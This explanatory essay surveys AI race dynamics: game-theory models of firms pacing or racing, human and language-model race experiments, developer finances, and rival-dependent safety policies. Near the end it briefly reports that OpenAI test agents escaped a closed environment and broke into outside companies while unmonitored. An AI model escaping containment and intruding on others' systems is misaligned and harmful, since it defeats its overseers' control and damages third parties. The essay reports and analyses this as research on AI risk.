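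Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model, but when there are few firms it may also make AGI safer, because each firm can do more safety work. Limiting access to computing power could then make AGI less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In their model, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, a firm's choices depend heavily on what it expects its rivals to do.

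### Two firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that question for two profit-maximising firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They published the model in September, soon after the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. The frontier is the more advanced firm's capability.

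A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g. This speed is between 0 and 1, and the firms do not control it. The firms face no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold, so a firm that pauses there remains exposed until the threshold catches up.

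Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both go at full speed, their profits grow at α − β a year. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour:

- **Racing:** Both firms always go at full speed.
- **Pacing:** If the firms are level, they go at full speed until they reach the threshold and then follow it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause and wait, but if they are far above it, they race. If one firm is ahead, the other goes at full speed to catch up, and the leader decides when, if ever, to slow down and let it.

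The easiest case to work out has a constant risk λ per year whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Suppose both firms start level with it and discount future profits at a rate r. Per dollar of current yearly profit, each firm's future profits are worth:

- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace for ever
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race for ever

Pacing is worth more to both firms when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

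The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, profits grow by 20% a year when the firms race and 10% when they pace, so pacing is jointly better if the yearly risk is above 10%. With a discount rate of 25%, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profits. Racing is worth 10 years of current profits if the yearly risk is 5%, 6.7 if it is 10%, and 5 if it is 15%.

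### When each outcome can last

That comparison shows which outcome is better for both firms, but not that a firm would slow down if it expected its rival to race. Two firms that slow down together each give up growth at rate (1 − g)(α − β), because each benefits from the other's slower progress. A leader that slows down alone gets no such benefit and gives up (1 − g)α. Its rival moves at the same speed whether or not the leader slows down, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the risk it avoids is greater than (1 − g)α.

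Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two quantities separate three regions. The example in the table uses α = 0.3 and β = 0.1.

| Yearly risk | In the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 10% | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | 10% to 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% | No | Yes |

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions and the threshold. If the risk grows as the frontier advances, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" risk, which is the constant risk that would give a race from the threshold the same value.

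Below the lower cutoff, neither firm can hold the other to a slower pace. If the firms are level and one starts racing, the frontier moves as fast as it would if both raced, so the racing firm faces the same risk. The most its rival can do to hurt its profits is race too. The first firm therefore gets at least the value of a joint race, which at this level of risk is more than the value of pacing.

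Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer joint pacing to a joint race, but each would gain by racing if the other's speed were fixed, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Grim trigger, a strategy in which both firms pace until one speeds up and then race forever, removes that gain. A firm that speeds up gets only the value of a joint race, because its rival responds before it can build a lead. The threat to race forever is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that will never slow down. The firms are then in something like a stag hunt, as the two developers are in the repeated game.

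Whether a firm paces or races depends on what it expects its rival to do. In a numerical example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm with a small lead can slow to the speed of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and has to start racing again. It earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start, so a leader that expects its rival to keep racing won't slow down.

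Above the upper cutoff, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. The argument works only for a firm that is already ahead. If two firms are level and one races, the other can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the racing firm still advances the frontier.

Whether the firms slow down also depends on where they start. Suppose they are level but already above the threshold, with a yearly risk of 12% and the other numbers as before. Waiting for safety to catch up is better than racing only if it takes less than about seven months. At a risk of 14%, the limit is about thirteen months. During the wait the firms earn no extra growth and remain exposed to disaster, so a long pause can leave them worse off than racing. They would agree to restraint more easily before they had moved far beyond the threshold.

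Faster safety progress also makes firms more willing to pace, because they give up less growth by following the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example fall from 10% and 15% to 5% and 7.5%. Firms are also more willing to pace if the danger is greater. If the risk rises with distance from the threshold, caring more about future profits has the same effect.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

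A rival can respond at once only if it can see what the other firm is doing. AI companies often have internal models more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this gap as a lag of L years between developing a capability and releasing it. In their model, capabilities earn profits, create risk and become visible to the rival only at release.

A firm can then race for L years before its rival notices. By that time it has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival starts racing immediately. With constant risk, the value of breaking away is

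(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b,

where a = r + λ − α + gβ and b = r + λ − α + β. The first term covers the period in which the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. A longer lag always makes breaking away more valuable, and pacing can last only while its own value is at least as high.

The longest lag under which pacing can last depends heavily on β, which measures how much a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits. The next table compares two industries in which joint racing brings the same 20% growth. Both have g = 0.5, a 25% discount rate and a yearly risk of 12%, so pacing is worth 6.7 in each.

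| | α = 0.3, β = 0.1 | α = 0.6, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above which pacing is jointly better | 10% | 10% |
| Risk above which pacing survives any lag | 15% | 30% |
| Value of breaking away with a one-year lag | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| Longest lag at which pacing can last | 3.2 years | 8 months |

Where rivals take more of each other's profits, a hidden lead is worth more, so pacing breaks down at a much shorter lag. If the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any lag, because a developer wouldn't benefit from breaking away even if its rival never found out. If the risk is too low for pacing to be jointly better, no reduction in the lag will make it last.

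A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines firms that cannot restart once they stop. There too, when firms are slower to see that a rival has stopped, they push the frontier further and raise the risk of disaster. Each firm keeps going, hoping the other will stop first.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams are safest when they know nothing about one another. The results differ because those teams choose their safety level only once. They can learn how close the race is, but they cannot enforce restraint by responding to what a rival does later. Firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can use what they learn to retaliate. Openness about internal progress is therefore more likely to help when rivals can react quickly and have something to gain from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the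 lag.

### More firms, newcomers and everyone else

With only two firms, each knows whom to watch and punish. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers larger numbers, with each lab choosing a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over time. A rate of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by enough. Under a common rule for all labs, the required reduction is 0.0025, which just covers the cost of receiving profits later. When labs compete, the requirement is 0.050 for two labs, about 0.083 for three and 0.106 for four. With three labs, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which raises the requirement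 from 0.0025 to 0.0075. The remaining 0.075 comes from the better chance of winning the market that a month's head start brings.

The period that Gan studies begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two competing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three competing labs | 18 months | 75% |
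| Four competing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan's figures for three labs are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of competition so that three labs choose the speed assumed for them. The other rows show what would follow if those assumptions were right, and they are not forecasts. Each lab keeps to a fixed research share, so it can't threaten to speed up if a rival does. The model therefore leaves out the threat that supports pacing between two firms.

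Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would have to take into account all the danger its research created. Real open-source releases fall short of this because labs publish late and keep some findings private. Foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

All these models fix the number of competitors in advance, so they can't show whether firms would continue to hold back if a new one entered. A newcomer could more easily catch firms that had slowed down. If it had little profit to protect, it would also lose less from a disaster or a renewed race, so the threat that restrains established firms might not deter it.

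The models also leave out harm to people outside the race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took wider losses into account. In the example with cutoffs of 10% and 15%, both firms prefer racing at a yearly risk of 8%. If they race for ten years from the threshold, the chance of a disaster is about 55%. The firms accept that risk because their profits grow faster in the meantime, but bystanders would face the same disaster without sharing the profits.

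## What people and language models do in experimental races

In the race models, players work out which choice is best for them and expect their rivals to do the same. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by putting people, and then language models (AI systems that read and write text), into simplified races.

### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Both players then saw each other's choice and position. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize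 if they were tied.

Players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Unsafe was therefore faster and earned more points in each round, whichever move the other player made. But at the end of the race, the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback that wiped out all their points from that race. The loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the race. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

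Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each (9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize). Two players who always choose Unsafe get 68 points each (18 from the rounds and 50 from the prize), but they keep these points only if they avoid a setback, so each expects 68 × (1 − maximum risk). The table also shows the payoffs when one player always chooses Safe and the other always chooses Unsafe.

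| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

When the maximum risk is 10%, the pair does slightly better if both players choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. At the higher levels, both do far worse if both choose Unsafe. If players had to choose either Safe or Unsafe for the whole race, they would face a prisoner's dilemma only at a maximum risk between about 13% and 52%, and the experiment did not test any level in that range. In the 60% race, a player should choose Safe if they think the rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. In the 90% race, that threshold falls to 3%.

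But players could switch between the two moves, which makes cheating more attractive than it appears from the table. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step. Even in the 90% race, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player who makes it can expect about 99 points instead of 59. A careful player can deter this only by responding to Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves.

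### What the players responded to

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data from 338 participants supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, although mutual Unsafe play was worth four times as much at 60% as at 90%.

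Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% races after seeing the first results. Players in these races chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which was just significantly different from either of the other groups in a simple comparison (p = 0.049). However, 69% of these players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference in Unsafe choices was not significant in regressions that accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

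They then searched the 2,888 decisions made after the first round for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. The odds were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), so someone who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). When the regression left out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and was no longer significant (p = 0.113). But after a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose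 Unsafe again.

Exploratory findings deserve less weight than confirmed predictions, because a search through many possible patterns will turn up some by chance. The response to rivals is the more credible of the two. It appears in every version of the main regression that includes the rival's last move, and people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas also tend to copy their partners. But the estimated effect falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

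Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people less careful. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone.

### The same race played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same two-player race to seven language models, with the same model playing both companies in each game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe less often than people did, at 22% and 33%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to people at 54%.

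The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The table shows the share of unsafe moves at each maximum risk for people and for the five models whose rates Pham and colleagues list separately. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
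| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to changes in risk. It played Unsafe on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. These choices earn the pair the most at both levels. People barely changed their behaviour as the risk rose.

Players with similar averages can play very differently. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while nearly all the races by the two Claude models fell into just two, both of which began with mutual Safe moves. For people and Claude Sonnet 5, the best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's last one, but GPT-5-nano's choices were linked mainly to its position in the race. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but its moves had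 no similarly strong predictor.

Instructions changed the models' behaviour far more than measured attitudes to risk changed people's. Pham and colleagues tested several models with descriptions of the company's executive that ranged from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model's rate of unsafe play in these races therefore does little to predict how it would act under a different prompt.

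It's also unclear how well the models understood the race, since a model can make plausible moves without keeping track of who is ahead. Pham and colleagues report a detailed comprehension test only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%.

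### Races with more than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies for either model. The experiment can't isolate the effect of extra competitors, which in theory usually make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs also changed with group size. All the companies shared a fixed amount in each round, and each company that chose Safe lost 1 point. If all chose Safe, each gained 0.33 points a round in a group of three, broke even in a group of four, and lost 0.2 points in a group of five. The prompts also grew longer with group size, and there were only ten races for each combination of model,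 risk and group size.

The effect of falling behind is hard to measure in these races. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, to 63% for leaders and 50% for those in last place. Pham and colleagues point out that unsafe moves cover more ground, so companies that take more risks tend to end up in front, which means the leaders may have been reckless before they led. The human results have the same problem, since nobody assigned people their positions at random.

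### Dilemmas told as stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released in 2024 and 2025 on one-off choices instead of a long race. An AI model wrote and filtered the 1,535 scenarios, which are based on a public catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario puts two parties in one of six simple games, and 490 of the scenarios are prisoner's dilemmas and 317 are stag hunts. In one scenario, the heads of machine learning at two rival companies must each decide whether to delay a system that will run power grids or release it before finishing the alignment work meant to stop it from behaving in unintended ways.

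A model read the story from each side separately and chose an action for each side. The result counted as socially best if the two actions gave the two parties the highest combined payoff. The score therefore leaves out bystanders, who are at risk in many of the stories.

On average, the models reached the socially best result in 61% of all scenarios and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, though the individual rates behind the 47% spanned nearly the full range from 0% to 100%. The table also includes chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.

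| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

Gemini 3 Flash usually cooperated in games like the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperative partner, but rarely in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where it could gain by defecting. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, doing worse in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas.

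How the choice was presented made a large difference. Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories lowered the share of socially best results by 10.6 percentage points. Removing the story and showing only a table of payoffs led nearly all the models to choose the dominant strategy, which nearly eliminated cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation fell from about 50% to 3% across the 14 models still available for that test, and from 98% to zero for Claude Opus 4.5. The stories gave the models other things to consider, such as harm to the public, and the models mentioned fairness and collective welfare more often in their written reasoning when the result was good for both parties.

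Cooperation also depended on the partner. Because the models answered for each side independently, Cobben and colleagues could pair one model's answer with another's. In the prisoner's dilemma, mixed pairs reached the socially best result 13 percentage points less often than pairs of the same model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the drop was 44 points, because most of the other models defected more often than it did.

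Cobben and colleagues gave six of the models stories with additions that might encourage cooperation. The most effective addition was a respected mediator who privately recommended the cooperative action, which raised the share of socially best results from 62% to 93%. The mediator in effect told the model which option to choose, so the gain may reflect willingness to follow advice more than better coordination. Promises could make outcomes worse in chicken. When the story said that the other side had promised to give way, models often pressed ahead. The share of cases in which both sides did so, with disastrous results, rose from 6% to 26% with a message and to 38% with a binding contract. Askell and colleagues' warning that trust can make cooperation less attractive in chicken held for these models.

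### From experimental players to companies

Players in the human experiment competed for a £2 prize, on top of a £2 fee for taking part. They had two minutes to make each decision and no engineers, investors or regulators to answer to. A company head with billions at stake may be more careful, or may feel much more pressure to win, and the experiment can't show which. But the results suggest that people may copy a rival's risky move even when raising the penalty from 60% to 90% has little effect on them.

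The risk in that race was also private, since one player's setback did not hurt the other. This affects how to interpret the results about falling behind. A player who expected to lose had nothing to lose by choosing Unsafe, because losers faced no setback and unsafe moves paid more in every round. In many of the theoretical models, by contrast, a disaster hurts every company, so a company that is behind can still be harmed by its own recklessness.

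Experiments on shared risk use a different game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original version, in which six people received €40 each and had ten rounds to put a total of €120 into a common fund. If the group fell short, everyone could lose whatever they had kept. An equal split would have cost each person €20 and left them with €20 for certain. With a 90% risk of loss, a person who gave nothing would have kept €4 on average if the group failed. Even at that risk, only about half the groups reached the target. People gave more when the risk was high, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, but most groups narrowly missed the target.

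Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave a version of this game to five language models. In groups where every player was the same model, four of the five models gave roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. At a 10% risk, this left each player with about 20 units, whereas each could have expected 36 if everyone had given nothing. Four of the five gave even when there was no risk. These models cooperated more reliably than people, but apparently out of habit rather than in response to the danger. In groups that mixed two models, a single player that stopped giving in the last round often made the whole group fail.

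## Why one company finds it hard to hold back alone

A careful developer's payoff when its rivals are careless (S in the earlier games) depends on customers, investors, staff and influence over the rules. Company accounts and a few pauses in 2026 give partial evidence of that payoff. No one has measured much harm to developers from the short pauses. A long pause would probably do far more harm, because rivals are only weeks or months behind.

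### Sales and bills

Anthropic published detailed accounts in late 2026 while preparing to go public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, debt that can turn into shares.

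According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), Anthropic has promised to buy or lease $895.4 billion worth of goods and services, and expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing. The $895.4 billion alone equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic doesn't owe it all at once, but it will struggle to pay unless its revenue keeps growing or investors make up the difference.

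A company that delays a new model can still sell its old ones, so it mainly risks losing growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% between the second and third quarters. If it kept rising at that rate, the company would take in about $62 billion over the next six months. If a pause stopped growth, the company would take in $34 billion, or $28 billion less. If the pause only halved the growth rate, the loss would be about $15 billion. The company would still have to pay its computing bills during a pause. The actual loss depends on how much of the growth comes from new models, which is a guess.

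A developer that stops training can offset part of the loss by using the same chips to serve customers when capacity is short. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because its new model, Astra, was using so much computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

### What six months does to a three-month lead

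Many customers pay for the most capable model even though cheaper ones keep improving. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes the market as a balance between that demand and the very large savings customers can make once a free, openly licensed model can do the same task. A developer can therefore charge the most for work that only the newest models can do, but only for a limited time.

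In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

Suppose a developer with a three-month lead pauses for six months. Measure progress in months of work at the normal rate, so that

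new lead = old lead + own progress − rival's progress.

| What happens during the six months | Own progress | Rival's progress | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer stops and the rival continues | 0 | 6 | 3 months behind |
| The developer continues at half speed | 3 | 6 | Level |
| The developer stops, and the rival slows to half speed without a leader to copy | 0 | 3 | Level |
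| The developer delays only the release and keeps training | 6 | 6 | 3 months ahead |

In the first row, the rival catches up after three months and sells the better model for the next three, and the developer restarts from behind. This assumes that the pause stops all useful progress and that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's. The second assumption is doubtful for followers that learn from the leader's published methods or train on its models' output.

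In the last row, the developer loses sales for only about three months, from when the rival's public model overtakes its own until the developer releases its latest work. This kind of delay protects the public from the released product, but it doesn't remove the danger from models inside the company or their value to the company's own research.

The lead over other closed models is much shorter than three months. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October 2026. Three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the firm ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's newest model, the company's fourth in seven weeks. A developer with a three-week lead that stopped for six months would end up more than five months behind.

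However, a developer that falls months behind on benchmarks won't necessarily lose customers. Some stay because switching is a nuisance, and some don't need the best model. The developer may also catch up faster than it could have advanced alone, because it can copy the developers ahead of it.

### Investors, staff and influence

Investors pay for expected growth. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. When their leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, AI shares fell. OpenAI put off its listing, citing its safety work.

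Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November, which the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. Its chief executive had called for a slowdown two months earlier, so talk of restraint did not scare investors away. But the sale doesn't show how they would have reacted to actual restraint, because Anthropic was still releasing new models.

A developer that stops could also lose researchers who want to work on the most capable systems. But in the best-known departure of 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI threatened humanity, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts. Siddiqui also lists resignations among the pressures that led OpenAI to consider slowing down. A company that keeps racing can therefore lose staff too, though a few prominent resignations don't show what most researchers would do.

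A company that holds back alone also loses influence, which is the hardest loss to measure. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the disclosure prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. A company that had held back and had only an older model would have had no comparable findings to disclose.

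### Safety rules that depend on rivals

These pressures appear in the companies' own safety rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the company's policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities and setting the safeguards they need. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

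Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer quoted that wording when Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

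Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. An appendix sets out promises that depend on competitors. The strongest ones concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

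| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
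| A competitor is close, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No specific promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row covers cases that the other three leave out, and it may be the usual situation. When leads last for weeks, a developer will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. It also can't easily learn how well a rival protects an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes Anthropic for no longer being committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first.

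### When every company has such a clause

Once a rival has released a system that helps people attack computer networks, a company considering its own position has little reason to withhold a similar one. Withholding it would lose the company sales and do little to stop attackers.

If every developer had OpenAI's clause and followed it exactly, none could be the first to relax its safeguards, because the clause applies only after someone else releases a poorly protected system. A single developer with no such rule could release that system. Suppose safeguards are scored out of ten, most developers are at 8, and a newcomer releases a model at 4. The others may then lower their safeguards to anything above 4. Safeguards will fall no further as long as each developer stays more protective than the newcomer and judges its rivals correctly.

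Developers can keep lowering their safeguards if they underestimate one another's. Suppose two developers both start with safeguards at a strength of 8. Each believes the other's are two points weaker than they are, and sets its own one point above that estimate. One moves to 7. The other mistakes that for a 5 and moves to 6, the first mistakes that for a 4 and moves to 5, and so on. Throughout, each believes it is the more careful of the two. OpenAI's requirement to confirm a change in the risks before responding is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but outsiders can't easily check how well it does so.

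Small additions to risk can also add up. Suppose the first unprotected release creates a 10% chance of serious harm, and each later one adds only two percentage points because most attackers can already use the first. Four more companies can each say truthfully that their own release changes little, yet together they raise the risk from 10% to 18%. Anthropic calls this reasoning "marginal risk analysis". If it plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that elects most of the board must approve the risk report. The company must also publish how it compares with competitors and disclose when it thinks the absolute risk is high. These steps make the reasoning easier to challenge, but they do not limit the total risk.

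These clauses have some merit even when every developer has one. A developer that expects its rivals to relax their own precautions in response has less to gain from carelessness, much as the threat of renewed racing supports joint pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the threat deters only a company that values its rivals' restraint, and carrying it out exposes everyone else to more danger.

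A company can also change its rules just when they begin to hold it back. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after finding that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited its systems, which may well be true. The old rules still had some effect, because OpenAI paused work on Astra and applied stronger safeguards before releasing it.

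### Has competition shortened testing?

The companies' documents show that speed affects how they test. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 update that it had built automated tests to keep up with a "faster cadence" of model improvements, though experts still examine some capabilities in depth. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. Anthropic also acknowledges in its current policy that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

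None of these statements shows a company skipping a test because a rival was about to release. Automated tests may be better as well as faster, and allowing six months between assessments may make the assessments better. The admission about priorities comes closest to direct evidence, but it describes a conflict and not how it was resolved.

The Decoder reported in its article on OpenAI's 2025 update that the company had reportedly shortened its safety reviews considerably since the release of GPT-4. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). If the safety reviews did get shorter, competition is a plausible cause, but better tools or growing confidence could also have shortened them.

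Some failures can be explained more simply, by a company misjudging its own model. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company moving more slowly might have noticed the problem, but it could also have made the same mistake.

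### What happened when companies held back

Anthropic was the first company to hold back in 2026. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. About nine weeks later, on 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

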